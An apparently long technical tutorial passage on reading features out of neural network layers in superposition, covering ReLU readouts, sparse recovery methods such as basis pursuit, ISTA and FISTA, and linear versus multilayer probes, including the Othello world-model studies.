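The errors with two active features have a different cause. In that case the activation vector still determines the feature values, because at least one feature is zero and only one solution is possible. Subtracting the lowest reading from all three and multiplying by 2/3 gives that solution. In the example with readings 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, this correctly gives 1, 0.4 and 0. A separate ReLU for each feature cannot do this calculation, because it requires comparing the readings with one another.

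If the features are either on or off, a cutoff of 1/4 on each reading correctly identifies every pattern except the one with all three on. When each feature is independently on 10% of the time, the cutoff has an R² of about 0.99, compared with about 0.94 for the plain ReLU and 0.67 for the best linear readout.

### How a negative bias removes interference and shrinks readings

In both examples, every overlap is negative, so a ReLU can remove the interference from a single active feature without any bias. This is possible for at most 2m directions in m neurons, and antipodal pairs reach that limit. With more directions, some overlaps must be positive.

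The pentagon, with five directions in a plane, is the smallest case. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have an overlap of about 0.31. When one feature is active, the reading for each of its two neighbours is 0.31, which a ReLU leaves unchanged because it is positive. Adding a bias of −0.31 before the ReLU reduces the neighbours' readings to zero but also lowers the active feature's reading from 1 to 0.69.

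A smaller bias spreads the error more evenly. With a bias of −c and one feature on, the total squared error is

c² + 2(0.31 − c)²

which is smallest when c is about 0.21, or two-thirds of the overlap. The active feature then reads 0.79 and its neighbours 0.10 each, and the total error falls from 0.19 to 0.06. If an active feature disturbed N inactive ones equally, the best c would be N/(N + 1) times the overlap. Shrinking the one correct reading is worth more when it prevents many small false ones.

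For on/off features, dividing the readout by 0.69 undoes the shrinkage caused by a bias of −0.31. This does not work for graded values, because after the same rescaling a feature with value 0.5 is read as 0.28, and any feature below 0.31 is read as zero.

In larger layers, many weak overlaps add up to something like random noise. *Emergent phases of superposition* analyses a layer that represents slightly more features than it has neurons. In this layer, the bias is a negative multiple of the noise's standard deviation, and the signal's scaling also moves slightly away from 1.

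Training can also shrink readings by scaling them down. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a network that learned to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, each active 2% of the time. Its training loss used the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors especially heavily. When a single feature was active, the corresponding output rose with a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1. The paper attributes the lower slope to interference, because lower outputs for active features also mean less leakage into the far more numerous inactive ones.

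A bias can hide or reveal a feature, but it cannot change which inputs score higher before the ReLU. Samanta and colleagues kept the feature directions fixed and trained networks to stop outputting one feature of an antipodal pair. The output then ranked inputs with the feature above inputs without it only 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Restoring only the old bias raised this to 81.5% on average over 100 networks. It reached 94.6% when the test compared inputs containing only this feature with inputs containing only its partner. Interference from other features accounts for much of the gap between these two results, and no bias can correct the rankings that interference reverses.

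### When features are correlated

Interference can also help a readout if features tend to occur together, as words do in text. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders, some with a ReLU at the output and some without, on about 1.6 million chunks of Wikipedia text.

The simplest case of helpful interference has two words that always occur together and one neuron that stores both with a weight of 1/√2. The reading for word 1 is then f₁/2 + f₂/2. Half of it is interference, but because f₂ always equals f₁, the total is exactly right. The same happens whenever the features vary in at most m independent ways. The interference in the best linear reading of feature i is then

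(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ

which is exactly what the feature's own contribution, ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ, leaves out. No ReLU is necessary.

A trained network's width partly determines whether it uses this arrangement. Prieto and colleagues made twelve artificial features correlated like the months of the year, so that neighbours in the cycle tended to be active together. With fewer than six neurons, the ReLU autoencoder placed the features in a circle, as the linear one did. With six to ten neurons, it used antipodal pairs. With twelve, it gave each feature a direction at right angles to the rest.

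Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also favours the linear solution. Using a ReLU to filter out interference requires feature directions with a length of about 1, so the squared weights add up to about n. The best linear solution needs a total of only m.

The networks trained on text combined both methods. A linear readout recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although no two of their directions were at right angles. In a network with 800 neurons, Prieto and colleagues counted 522 words, the most frequent ones, that a linear readout could recover and 4,073 that only a nonlinear one could. Their threshold of 0.5 is lenient, because a linear readout scores that much even on an antipodal pair.

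The readout for a single word can depend on both methods. The readout for "Beatles" had an R² above 0.5 on new text, but close to zero when "Beatles" was the only word in the input, so most of its reading came from related words. Those related words also raise the reading when "Beatles" is absent, and the ReLU and a negative bias suppress the resulting false positives. The drawback is a weak reading in unusual contexts, where such a readout is likely to miss the word. For example, the reading for "Christmas" on its own is only about 0.2, although the true value is 1.

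### A cutoff does not remove the quadratic cost

These gains seem to conflict with a theorem by Garg and colleagues. They consider on/off features and give each one its own weighted sum and cutoff. The sum must exceed the cutoff exactly when the feature is on, for every pattern with at most k features on. This is a weaker requirement than linear access, because the sum need not be close to 0 or 1. Yet for k < √n, their lower bound for linear access still applies, so the width must grow roughly with k². The width that suffices for linear access also suffices here, because a linear readout whose error is always below 0.5 can be compared with a cutoff of 0.5.

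Adding a bias and a ReLU to a linear readout v·h does not let it detect any feature that a cutoff on v·h could not. If ReLU(v·h + b) is positive exactly when the feature is on, then v·h exceeds −b exactly when the feature is on, so −b is a working cutoff. The same holds for any activation function that never decreases, so the bound for linear readouts also covers sparse autoencoder encoders of this form.

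The proof resembles the one for linear access. With each probe scaled so that vᵢ·wᵢ = 1, feature i alone gives a reading of 1 and the empty input gives 0, so the cutoff has to lie between 0 and 1. If the layer is too narrow, then by the earlier argument about large overlaps, there is a feature i whose probe has overlaps greater than 1/(k − 1) in absolute value with at least 2k other features. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign.

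- If they are positive, switching on those k features without feature i pushes the reading above 1 and causes a false alarm.
- If they are negative, switching on feature i together with k − 1 of them pushes the reading below 0, so the readout misses feature i.

Either way, one cutoff cannot handle every pattern.

### Typical patterns and worst-case patterns

The examples measure average error on sparse inputs, whereas the theorem requires a correct answer on every allowed pattern. At p = 0.01, the ReLU pair has an R² of 0.99 because both features are on in only one input in 10,000. But if all patterns with up to two active features are allowed, that one input makes the pair fail.

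In larger layers, the two requirements differ because of how interference adds up. Overlaps between random directions of length 1 are typically about 1/√m in size, with random signs. If the k active features are also random, their contributions partly cancel, and the total is around √(k/m). Someone trying to confuse a particular probe could choose k features whose overlaps with it all have the same sign, for a total of around k/√m or more. To keep interference below a fixed cutoff, m has to grow roughly in proportion to k in the random case and to k² in the chosen case.

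Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, make the random case precise. With random directions and k randomly chosen active features, a cutoff on each reading identifies all the features correctly, with high probability, once the width exceeds about

k (√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(n − k)))²

For a million features with ten active, this formula gives about 550 neurons, compared with about 22,000 for the earlier construction that covers every pattern. It is exact only in the limit of large k, and a layer of exactly this width would still make mistakes on a noticeable share of inputs. The best cutoff here is about 0.7, not 0.5, because there are far more inactive features that could be misread than active ones.

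The guarantee does not hold for every pattern in the 550-neuron layer. For a typical feature, there are ten others whose overlaps with it add up to about 1.9. If those ten were on and the feature itself were off, its readout would be almost twice as high as that of a feature that is on. But there are about 10⁵³ ways to choose ten features from a million, and a random choice would almost never produce such a large total. Li and colleagues also show that the required width returns to order k² log n if the active features may depend on the directions. They prove this for a related task, in which the readout decides for every pair of features whether both are on.

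In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) consider m² features in m neurons, with a random set of k features active, where k can grow almost in proportion to m. A cutoff of 1/2 identifies every active feature with high probability, but any linear readout that gives each feature its full strength still has an average squared error of order k/m. The cutoff works because it discards the small errors that a linear readout passes on.

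Real texts match neither the random case nor the worst case. Related words occur together and, in the networks of Prieto and colleagues, have similar directions, so their interference does not cancel as it would for a random set. But people do not write texts to confuse a particular probe. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 sets of directions from released models, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the weights of a language model. Each set reached a point, at between 13 and 45 active features, where at least one feature had no weighted sum and cutoff that worked for every pattern. Random directions reached this point with 4 to 40 more active features. These figures describe the worst feature on its worst patterns, so the same feature could still be readable on nearly all text. Testing this would require activations from real inputs, which the analysis did not use.

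## Solving for the active features one input at a time

Sparse coding solves for all the features together, whereas linear probes and ReLU readouts treat each feature separately. Given a dictionary of directions and a single activation vector h, it searches for a small set of active features whose directions add up to h. We assume for now that the dictionary is W, the true feature directions.

With more features than neurons, the equation Wf = h has infinitely many solutions, and the natural choice is the one with the fewest nonzero values. Finding it by trial is infeasible because the search is combinatorial (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009, *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*). With 1,000 features and ten of them active, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten to try.

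### Basis pursuit

Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001), in *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, replaced the number of nonzero values with their total size. Basis pursuit solves the problem

minimize |f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₙ| subject to Wf = h

The total is the L1 norm of f. Minimizing it is a linear program, which standard solvers can solve efficiently. Writing each fᵢ as a difference of two nonnegative numbers and minimizing the sum of all these numbers puts the problem in standard form. If the features cannot be negative, the total is f₁ + … + fₙ.

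A small example shows why this total favours few features. Let two neurons store three features along the directions

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1), w₃ = (1, 1)/√2

The feature values are nonnegative, and only one feature is active at a time. Suppose h = (1, 1). Projecting h onto each feature's direction gives 1, 1 and √2, so all three features seem active.

The nonnegative solutions of Wf = h all have f₃ = s and f₁ = f₂ = 1 − s/√2, for some s between 0 and √2. Their total is

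2 − (√2 − 1)s

which falls as s grows. The smallest total is at s = √2, where features 1 and 2 are zero. Basis pursuit therefore returns only the third feature, at √2, which is the correct answer.

Minimizing the sum of squares instead of the sum of absolute values would give 0.5, 0.5 and 0.71. Squares favour many small values over one large one, so all three features come out active again. This alternative is called the method of frames, and Chen and colleagues describe it as one of the established methods at the time. It is a linear readout because it multiplies h by a fixed matrix.

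### Why one ReLU is not enough

In the example, basis pursuit has a simple formula for any h = (h₁, h₂) with nonnegative entries:

f₁ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂), f₂ = ReLU(h₂ − h₁), f₃ = √2 · min(h₁, h₂)

One ReLU unit can therefore read feature 1 and another can read feature 2, but no single ReLU unit can read feature 3 exactly at every strength.

To see why, suppose ReLU(v·h + c) did so. When only feature 3 is active, with strength t, the output must be t, so (v·w₃)t + c = t for every positive t. Therefore c = 0 and v·w₃ = 1. Since w₃ = (w₁ + w₂)/√2, we have v·w₁ + v·w₂ = √2, so at least one of these two products is positive. The unit then also responds when only the corresponding feature is active, although its output should be zero.

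A cutoff on a weighted sum cannot detect feature 3 at every strength without sometimes being triggered by feature 1 or 2. If the sum stays below the cutoff for features 1 and 2 however strong they are, it also stays below the cutoff for feature 3, because feature 3's direction lies between theirs.

The task becomes possible if all features have the same strength. When the values are only 0 or 1, the unit ReLU((1 + √2)(h₁ + h₂ − 1)) outputs 1 for feature 3 and 0 for the others. But it wrongly outputs 0 when feature 3 has strength 0.5, and 2.4 when feature 1 has strength 2.

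### Two explanations for one activation vector

If two features can be active at once, h = (1, 1) can come from features 1 and 2, each at strength 1, or from feature 3 alone at strength √2. Because of this collision, no readout can be right in both cases. Basis pursuit picks the solution with the smallest total strength, which is feature 3, because √2 is less than 2.

Basis pursuit makes the same mistake whenever features 1 and 2 are active together: it assigns the part they share to feature 3. For instance, it turns the values 1, 0.3 and 0 into 0.7, 0 and 0.42. It recovers the other two pairs correctly, so if features 1 and 2 never occur together in the data, it makes no mistakes with up to two active features.

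The collision comes from the relation w₁ + w₂ − √2 w₃ = 0. *Decoding by Linear Programming* gives the general rule that if a weighted sum of a few directions is zero, splitting those directions into two groups gives two sparse explanations of the same vector. When feature values cannot be negative, the signs of the weights determine the groups, so here features 1 and 2 form one group and feature 3 forms the other. The same rule explains the earlier collision among three directions 120 degrees apart, where w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0.

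The condition is stricter for features that can take either sign. Two patterns that each have at most k active features differ in at most 2k places. All such patterns therefore have different activation vectors exactly when W maps no nonzero pattern with at most 2k active features to zero. This requires at least 2k neurons.

Even when the sparsest solution is unique, basis pursuit may not find it. If w₃ were the shorter vector (0.4, 0.4), feature 3 would need a value of 2.5 to explain h = (1, 1) alone. Features 1 and 2 need a total of only 2, so basis pursuit would return them instead. Scaling all directions to length 1 avoids this particular failure.

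More generally, any competing solution has the form f + z, where Wz = 0. Adding z can reduce the total only through its entries on active features, and its entries on inactive features always increase it. So if the k largest entries in magnitude of every such z make up less than half of its L1 norm, basis pursuit recovers every pattern with k active features. In the example, z is always a multiple of (1, 1, −√2). Its largest entry makes up 41% of the norm and its two largest make up 71%, so the guarantee covers one active feature but not two.

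### The restricted isometry property

A matrix W has the restricted isometry property if it nearly preserves the length of every sparse list of feature values. For a given s, the constant δₛ is the smallest number for which

(1 − δₛ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Wx‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖x‖²

holds for every list x with at most s nonzero entries. If δ₂ₖ is below 1, W sends no nonzero list with up to 2k nonzero entries to zero, so patterns with at most k active features cannot collide. If δ₂ₖ is below √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41, basis pursuit also finds the right pattern every time.

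Without the property, these guarantees no longer hold, though recovery may still succeed. In the three-direction example, δ₂ is about 0.71, so the second condition fails even for k = 1, but basis pursuit still recovers any single active feature. With two active features, the relevant constant reaches 1, and some distinct patterns produce the same activation vector. In intermediate cases, distinct patterns can have nearly identical activation vectors, so a little noise is enough to confuse them.

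Random directions have the restricted isometry property with high probability once the width is of order

k log(n/k)

For any fixed set of 2k random directions, the chance that lengths are seriously distorted shrinks exponentially as neurons are added. There are many such sets, but the logarithm of their number is only of order k log(n/k), so a width that is a large enough multiple of this makes it unlikely that any set has a serious distortion. *Compressed Sensing* shows that most choices of measurements are close to the best possible, and that basis pursuit is a near-optimal way to use them.

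Feature directions in trained networks are not random, so Shi and colleagues caution that one must check that the required property holds before applying the guarantee to these networks. An exact check is rarely feasible. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that even finding the smallest set of linearly dependent directions is typically intractable.

Overlaps between pairs of directions provide a cheaper test. Suppose that all directions have length 1 and that no two overlap by more than μ. If Wz = 0, taking the product with wᵢ shows that |zᵢ| is at most μ times the sum of the other entries' sizes. Each entry therefore makes up at most μ/(1 + μ) of the L1 norm of z, and by the earlier argument about halves, basis pursuit recovers every pattern with fewer than

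(1 + 1/μ)/2

active features. This test correctly allows one active feature in the three-direction example. For large layers it is too cautious. With 4,096 neurons and many more features, some overlap must be at least about 1/64, so the test can never guarantee recovery of more than 32 active features. As Shi and colleagues explain, restricted isometry can certify larger numbers because it considers whole sets of directions instead of the worst pair.

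### How much width this saves

The table compares the width of order k log(n/k) for sparse recovery with the lower bound Garg and colleagues proved for linear access. The values are for a million features, with natural logarithms and the unknown constants set to 1.

| Active features k | Sparse recovery: k ln(n/k) | Linear access: (k²/ln k) · ln(n/k) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 500 |
| 100 | 920 | 20,000 |
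| 1,000 | 6,900 | 1,000,000 |

The row for k = 100 contains the figures from Barin-Pacela and colleagues. All the rows show only how the requirements grow. At k = 1,000, the linear formula gives one neuron per feature.

Simulations suggest a constant of about 2 for the sparse formula. Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave a solver the true directions and varied the width, using 50 to 200 features with 3 to 10 active. Recovery became nearly perfect once the width passed about 2k ln(n/k), which is 46 neurons for 100 features with ten active. The same constant would give about 1,840 neurons for a million features with 100 active, well within a layer of 4,096, but this case is far larger than any they tested.

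Solving for the features jointly saves fewer neurons on typical patterns than the table suggests. For randomly chosen sets of on/off features, Li and colleagues' formula for separate cutoffs gives about 6,900 neurons for a million features with 100 active, between three and four times the 1,840 estimated for basis pursuit. The larger advantages of basis pursuit are that its guarantee covers every sparse pattern and that it recovers graded values exactly.

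### Gradient steps and shrinkage

Real activation vectors are rarely exact sums of a few feature directions. The usual remedy is to allow some error and minimize

½‖h − Wf‖² + λ(|f₁| + … + |fₙ|)

where λ sets the penalty on feature values relative to the error. ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, starts from f = 0 and repeats three operations:

1. Compute the residual r = h − Wf, the part of h that the current values leave unexplained.
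2. Add η(wᵢ·r) to each fᵢ, where η is the step size.
3. Move each value towards zero by ηλ, stopping at zero.

If the features are nonnegative, the whole step is

f ← ReLU(f + ηWᵀ(h − Wf) − ηλ)

A safe step size is η = 1/L, where L is the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW.

Starting from zero, the first step gives ReLU(ηWᵀh − ηλ), which is an ordinary ReLU readout with a negative bias. Later steps differ because they use the residual, so once one feature accounts for part of h, that part no longer counts as evidence for the others.

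In the three-direction example, L = 2. With h = (1, 1) and λ = 0.1, the first step gives 0.45, 0.45 and 0.66, so all three features are still active. Together they reconstruct 91% of h. Each later step lowers the first two features by about 0.007 and raises the third by about 0.010. The first two reach zero at step 63, and the third settles at 1.31, which is √2 minus λ.

Beck and Teboulle (2009), in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*, sped this up with FISTA. It applies the same step, but from a point further along the direction in which the values have been moving:

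y = f + β(f − f_previous)

At step s, β = (θₛ − 1)/θₛ₊₁, where θ₁ = 1 and θₛ₊₁ = (1 + √(1 + 4θₛ²))/2. As s grows, β rises from 0 towards 1, so steady movement in one direction speeds up. In the example, features 1 and 2 reach zero at step 20 instead of step 63.

Beck and Teboulle also proved how quickly the two methods approach the minimum. If f* is the solution, then after s steps from zero the objective exceeds its minimum by at most

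L‖f*‖²/(2s) for ISTA and 2L‖f*‖²/(s + 1)² for FISTA

These bounds guarantee an excess below 0.001 in the three-direction example after about 1,700 steps of ISTA or 83 of FISTA. In a test of sharpening a blurred photograph, FISTA reached a lower objective after 100 steps than ISTA did after 1,000.

These solvers use only W and the current activation vector. Unlike linear probes, they are not fitted to a training set, so they cannot come to rely on the feature combinations common in one. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran FISTA with the true directions, then trained a classifier on the recovered values to predict whether one feature exceeded 0.5. The classifier was right about 97% of the time on feature combinations held out of training, even with 10,000 features.

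### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit adds features one at a time. It computes the product of each direction with the residual, selects the direction with the largest product, and uses that product as the feature's value. It then subtracts the feature's contribution from the residual and repeats. For h = (1, 1), it selects feature 3 with a value of √2 and finishes after one step.

Matching pursuit does worse when similar directions are active together. Suppose f₁ = 1 and f₃ = 0.5, so h is about (1.35, 0.35). The readings are 1.35, 0.35 and 1.21, and matching pursuit selects feature 1 at 1.35. This value is too high because it includes part of feature 3's contribution. The residual is then (0, 0.35), which matches feature 2 best, so the method ends with features 1 and 2 instead of 1 and 3. Basis pursuit gets this input right because the true values have a smaller total (1.5) than the greedy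 answer (1.71).

Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive a general formula for how much matching pursuit inflates the value of the first feature it selects. If two active features have values α₁ and α₂ and their directions overlap by ρ, selecting the first feature gives it the value α₁ + ρα₂ instead of α₁. Plain matching pursuit never revises this value, whereas ISTA and FISTA adjust all the values at every step and can set a feature's value back to zero.

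A refinement, orthogonal matching pursuit, refits the values of all selected features by least squares after each step. This corrects inflated values but does not remove wrongly selected features. Chen and colleagues describe an artificial signal that is an equal mixture of ten directions from a dictionary of 1,024. The other 1,014 directions each overlap the signal by about 0.45, compared with 0.32 for each of the ten real components. Orthogonal matching pursuit selects all the wrong directions before any of the right ones.

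Chen and colleagues give a less contrived example, a signal made of two tones with nearly equal frequencies. Matching pursuit first chose a frequency between the two and then made a long series of corrections, while basis pursuit identified both tones. Greedy selection still works perfectly when all the directions are at right angles, and it may be good enough when overlaps are small.

### Noise and the number of active features

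Noise tends to add false features. If h is (1.02, 0.98) instead of (1, 1), basis pursuit has to reproduce h exactly, including the noise, so it returns feature 3 at 1.39 and feature 1 at 0.04. The version with λ = 0.1 returns feature 3 alone, at 1.31. A larger λ tolerates more noise but shrinks the values further and removes weak features. Refitting the values of the selected features by least squares undoes the shrinkage, and here gives 1.41.

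*Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* considers a version of basis pursuit that only requires the solution to reproduce h to within the noise level. It proves that, under a restricted isometry condition, the error in the recovered values is at most a constant times the size of the noise, and that no method can do fundamentally better. The result also covers inputs with a few large feature values and many small ones, which are probably closer to what a real layer contains. For these inputs, the error is almost as low as if one had known all the values and kept only the largest.

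*Noisy Signal Recovery via Iterative Reweighted L1-Minimization* (2009) analyses a method that solves the problem repeatedly, each time with a lower penalty on features that came out large in the previous round. For δ₂ₖ = 0.2, its theorem limits the error to about four times the noise, provided that every active feature is at least 17 times as large as the noise.

None of the L1 methods requires k in advance, but the penalized version requires a value for λ. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 2, using the true directions. The average correlation between recovered and true features peaked at about 0.95, for λ between roughly 0.1 and 0.5. They could find this range because they knew the true feature values. For a trained network, one has to choose λ by indirect measures such as reconstruction error. Matching pursuit has a similar difficulty, since it needs a rule for when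 to stop.

The number of features that basis pursuit returns gives some indication of whether a sparse explanation exists. Chen and colleagues explain that a linear program of this kind has a solution with at most m nonzero values, and exactly m for a generic h. If the solution has far fewer active features than there are neurons, h is unusually well suited to the dictionary. If it has m active features, either h is not a sparse sum of these directions or noise has hidden that it is. In the example, the noisy vector (1.02, 0.98) gave two active features in two neurons.

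### Features with similar directions

Related features in trained networks often have similar directions, as Prieto and colleagues found for words that occur together, and a single such pair can break the condition δ₂ₖ < 0.41 for the whole dictionary. For two directions of length 1, δ₂ equals the size of their overlap, so the condition fails if any pair is less than about 66 degrees apart. Recovery may fail only for patterns that involve that pair, but the theorem no longer guarantees it for any pattern.

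Similar directions also make a solver more sensitive to noise. Suppose two directions overlap by 0.99, an angle of about 8 degrees. Replacing one feature at strength 1 with the other changes the activation vector by only 0.14, so noise of that size can make the solver select the wrong one. The sum of the two values is much easier to estimate than their difference. A solver may therefore reliably detect that the text mentions a winter month but fail to determine whether it is December or January.

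### The cost of solving each input separately

A linear readout of all n features takes about mn multiplications per activation vector. Each step of ISTA or FISTA takes about twice that, because it multiplies once by W and once by Wᵀ. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say FISTA usually takes 100 to 300 steps. With 200 steps, it needs about 400 times as many multiplications as the linear readout. For a million features and 4,096 neurons, that is about 1.6 trillion multiplications per activation vector, and a language model produces an activation vector at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word).

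For smaller dictionaries, one can compute the table of overlaps WᵀW once and reuse it, which combines the two multiplications into one. For a million features, this table would have a trillion entries. Matching pursuit needs only one step per active feature, but each step depends on the one before, so it makes poor use of GPUs.

General solvers for linear programs struggle at much smaller sizes. Chen and colleagues needed then-recent advances in algorithms to solve a linear program with 212,992 variables, which came from a signal of length 8,192. FISTA is practical for moderately large dictionaries on current hardware. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran it for 200 steps per activation vector, with 16,384 learned directions, on activations from Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google.

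## Probes with hidden layers

A multilayer probe is a small neural network that takes a layer's activation vector and predicts a feature. With one hidden layer and several possible labels, it computes

p = softmax(A · ReLU(Bh + c) + d)

where A and B are matrices of weights, c and d are lists of constants, and the softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Each row of B defines one hidden unit, a weighted sum of activations followed by a ReLU. As with a linear probe, researchers use labelled examples. They adjust A, B, c and d by gradient descent until the correct labels get high probability, while the network under study stays fixed. Unlike sparse coding, this requires no knowledge of the feature directions.

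### What a hidden layer adds

In the earlier example with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2 and one active feature, no single ReLU unit could read feature 3 at every strength. The correct reading is √2 times the smaller of h₁ and h₂, and two hidden units are enough to compute it:

f₃ = √2 · ReLU(h₁) − √2 · ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

The second unit subtracts the excess whenever h₁ is the larger of the two.

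Exact decoding sometimes requires more than one hidden layer. With three directions 120 degrees apart and up to two active features, the exact solution subtracts the lowest reading from the other two. Two hidden layers can find the lowest reading by comparing two readings, then comparing the lower one with the third. One hidden layer can only approximate the solution, because each of its units bends the output along an entire straight line, while the exact solution bends along three half-lines that meet at the origin. With enough layers and units, a probe could carry out the steps of ISTA, since each step is a weighted sum followed by a ReLU.

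Training may not find these solutions, and a hidden layer does not make up for feature combinations missing from the training data.

### A probe can compute the answer itself

The flexibility that lets a probe remove interference also lets it construct features that the layer does not store. Suppose a layer has two neurons that hold f₁ and f₂ separately, each on half the time, and the label is "exactly one of the two is on" (their XOR). The label is uncorrelated with either neuron, so the best linear probe has an R² of 0. A probe with two hidden units gets every case right:

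ReLU(f₁ + f₂) − 2 · ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1)

In this example and the previous one, a linear probe fails and a probe with a hidden layer succeeds. In the previous example, feature 3 had a direction in the probed layer, and the hidden units only removed interference from its reading. In this example, the probed layer stores two other features, and the probe combines them into a third. We can't tell from the probe's score whether the layer stored the feature or the probe computed it.

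Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve everything about the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task. Simple probes are less prone to this, but they miss features stored in a form that a weighted sum cannot read.

### The Othello network

The best-known test of this trade-off involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that lie in a straight line between two of the mover's own, so a square's colour can change many times during a game.

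In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of Othello moves. Its input was only the names of the squares played, without a board, colours or rules. After training on 20 million random legal games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. When they removed all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorized games.

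Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4% at every layer. Probes with one hidden layer had their lowest error rate, 1.7%, at the seventh layer. Probes of the same kind had an error rate of about 26% at that layer of a network with random weights, so it is unlikely that the original probes were computing the board from the list of moves by themselves. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

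Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels. Instead of black and white, they labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" otherwise. On the same trained network, they obtained these error rates at the best layer for each probe:

| Probe | Labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
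| Linear | black, white, empty | 25.0% |
| One hidden layer | black, white, empty | 1.3% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

The two sets of labels contain the same information if you know whose turn it is. But a disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, so its colour is an XOR of two things the network stores: whose turn it is and whether the disc is "mine" or "yours". A linear probe can recognize empty squares but can do little better than guess the colours of the others. About half the squares are occupied on average over a game, so such a probe would be right about three-quarters of the time, which matches the linear probe's measured accuracy.

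The original nonlinear probe decoded real information, but it also converted the network's variable into the experimenters' variable. A linear probe's failure on one label is therefore weak evidence of a nonlinear representation, because a closely related label may be linearly readable. Variables that depend on a point of view, such as whose turn it is or who is speaking, seem especially worth trying. Nanda and colleagues give another example, a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. Whether this representation counts as linear depends on whether we define the feature as the distance or its square.

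Both groups also tested whether the network used the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe classified one square as a different colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missing legal moves and predicted illegal moves as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could reach.

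Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single vector at each layer. Pushing a disc from "yours" to "mine" left 0.10 errors on average, and pushing a square towards "empty" left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 without an edit. However, the network's representation of the board does not explain everything it does. Late in the game, the network often identified all the legal moves before the layer where the probes could read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may also use simpler rules at this stage, since most empty squares are then legal moves.

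Later studies support the idea that such networks represent the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe with relative labels works even in a one-layer transformer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reported that language models trained on Othello games in some cases identified the right board positions with up to 99% accuracy, without supervision linking moves to the board.

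### Sequences stored by magnitude

Relabelling does not always produce a linear reading. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent networks to repeat a list of up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a single activation vector, so at the end of the list that vector has to hold the entire sequence. Networks of every size they tried, from 48 to 1,024 neurons, learned to repeat at least 95% of sequences exactly.

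Giving every symbol its own direction at every position would take 270 directions. The smallest networks instead reused roughly the same 30 directions and marked position by magnitude, storing later symbols at smaller scales. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because reaching the inner layers requires peeling off the outer ones.

A single neuron and an alphabet of two symbols, +1 and −1, are enough to show how this works. Let the scales be 1, 0.4 and 0.16. The sequence +, −, + is then stored as

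1 − 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.76

The later symbols can never outweigh the first, so the sign of the total gives the first symbol, +. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.24, so the second symbol is −. Adding 0.4 leaves 0.16, so the third is +.

A linear probe cannot decode the second symbol. The symbol is + when the total is near 1.4 or −0.6 and − when it is near 0.6 or −1.4, so no single cutoff works. A probe with a hidden layer can decode it, but the number of alternating intervals doubles with each position. The ninth symbol would have 512 intervals, and since each hidden unit adds only one bend to the probe's output, a single hidden layer would need about 500 units.

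Csordás and colleagues found something similar in their real networks. The table shows how often different readouts succeeded on the final activation vector of networks with 64 neurons.

| Readout | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1% |
| Multilayer probe | 4% |
| Probe that peels off one symbol at a time | 97% |

The successful probe identifies the strongest symbol, subtracts it at the appropriate scale and repeats. This is very similar to matching pursuit, except that the probe learns the scales for each position in advance. The network can do the same because it receives each symbol it outputs as its next input. When Csordás and colleagues trained networks of the same size without this feedback, a linear probe decoded 89% of the sequences, so the way the original network read the vector had affected how it stored the sequence.

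They also tested the explanation by intervention. To replace symbol a with symbol b at position j, they added

sⱼ × (e_b − e_a)

to the activation vector, where e_a and e_b are learned vectors for the two symbols and sⱼ is a learned scale for the position (in practice, a separate scale for each neuron). They then checked whether the network output the edited sequence. For comparison, they looked for a separate linear subspace for each position, or for each pair of neighbouring symbols, and swapped its contents between two sequences.

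| Neurons | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scaled edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The evidence for an onion representation is that the scaled edit works in the small networks where both subspace methods fail. Success with the scaled edit alone would not be enough, because it works at every network size, including in large networks that do have separate subspaces. Removing the learned change in scale between positions reduced the edit's accuracy in the 64-neuron network from 87% to 21%.

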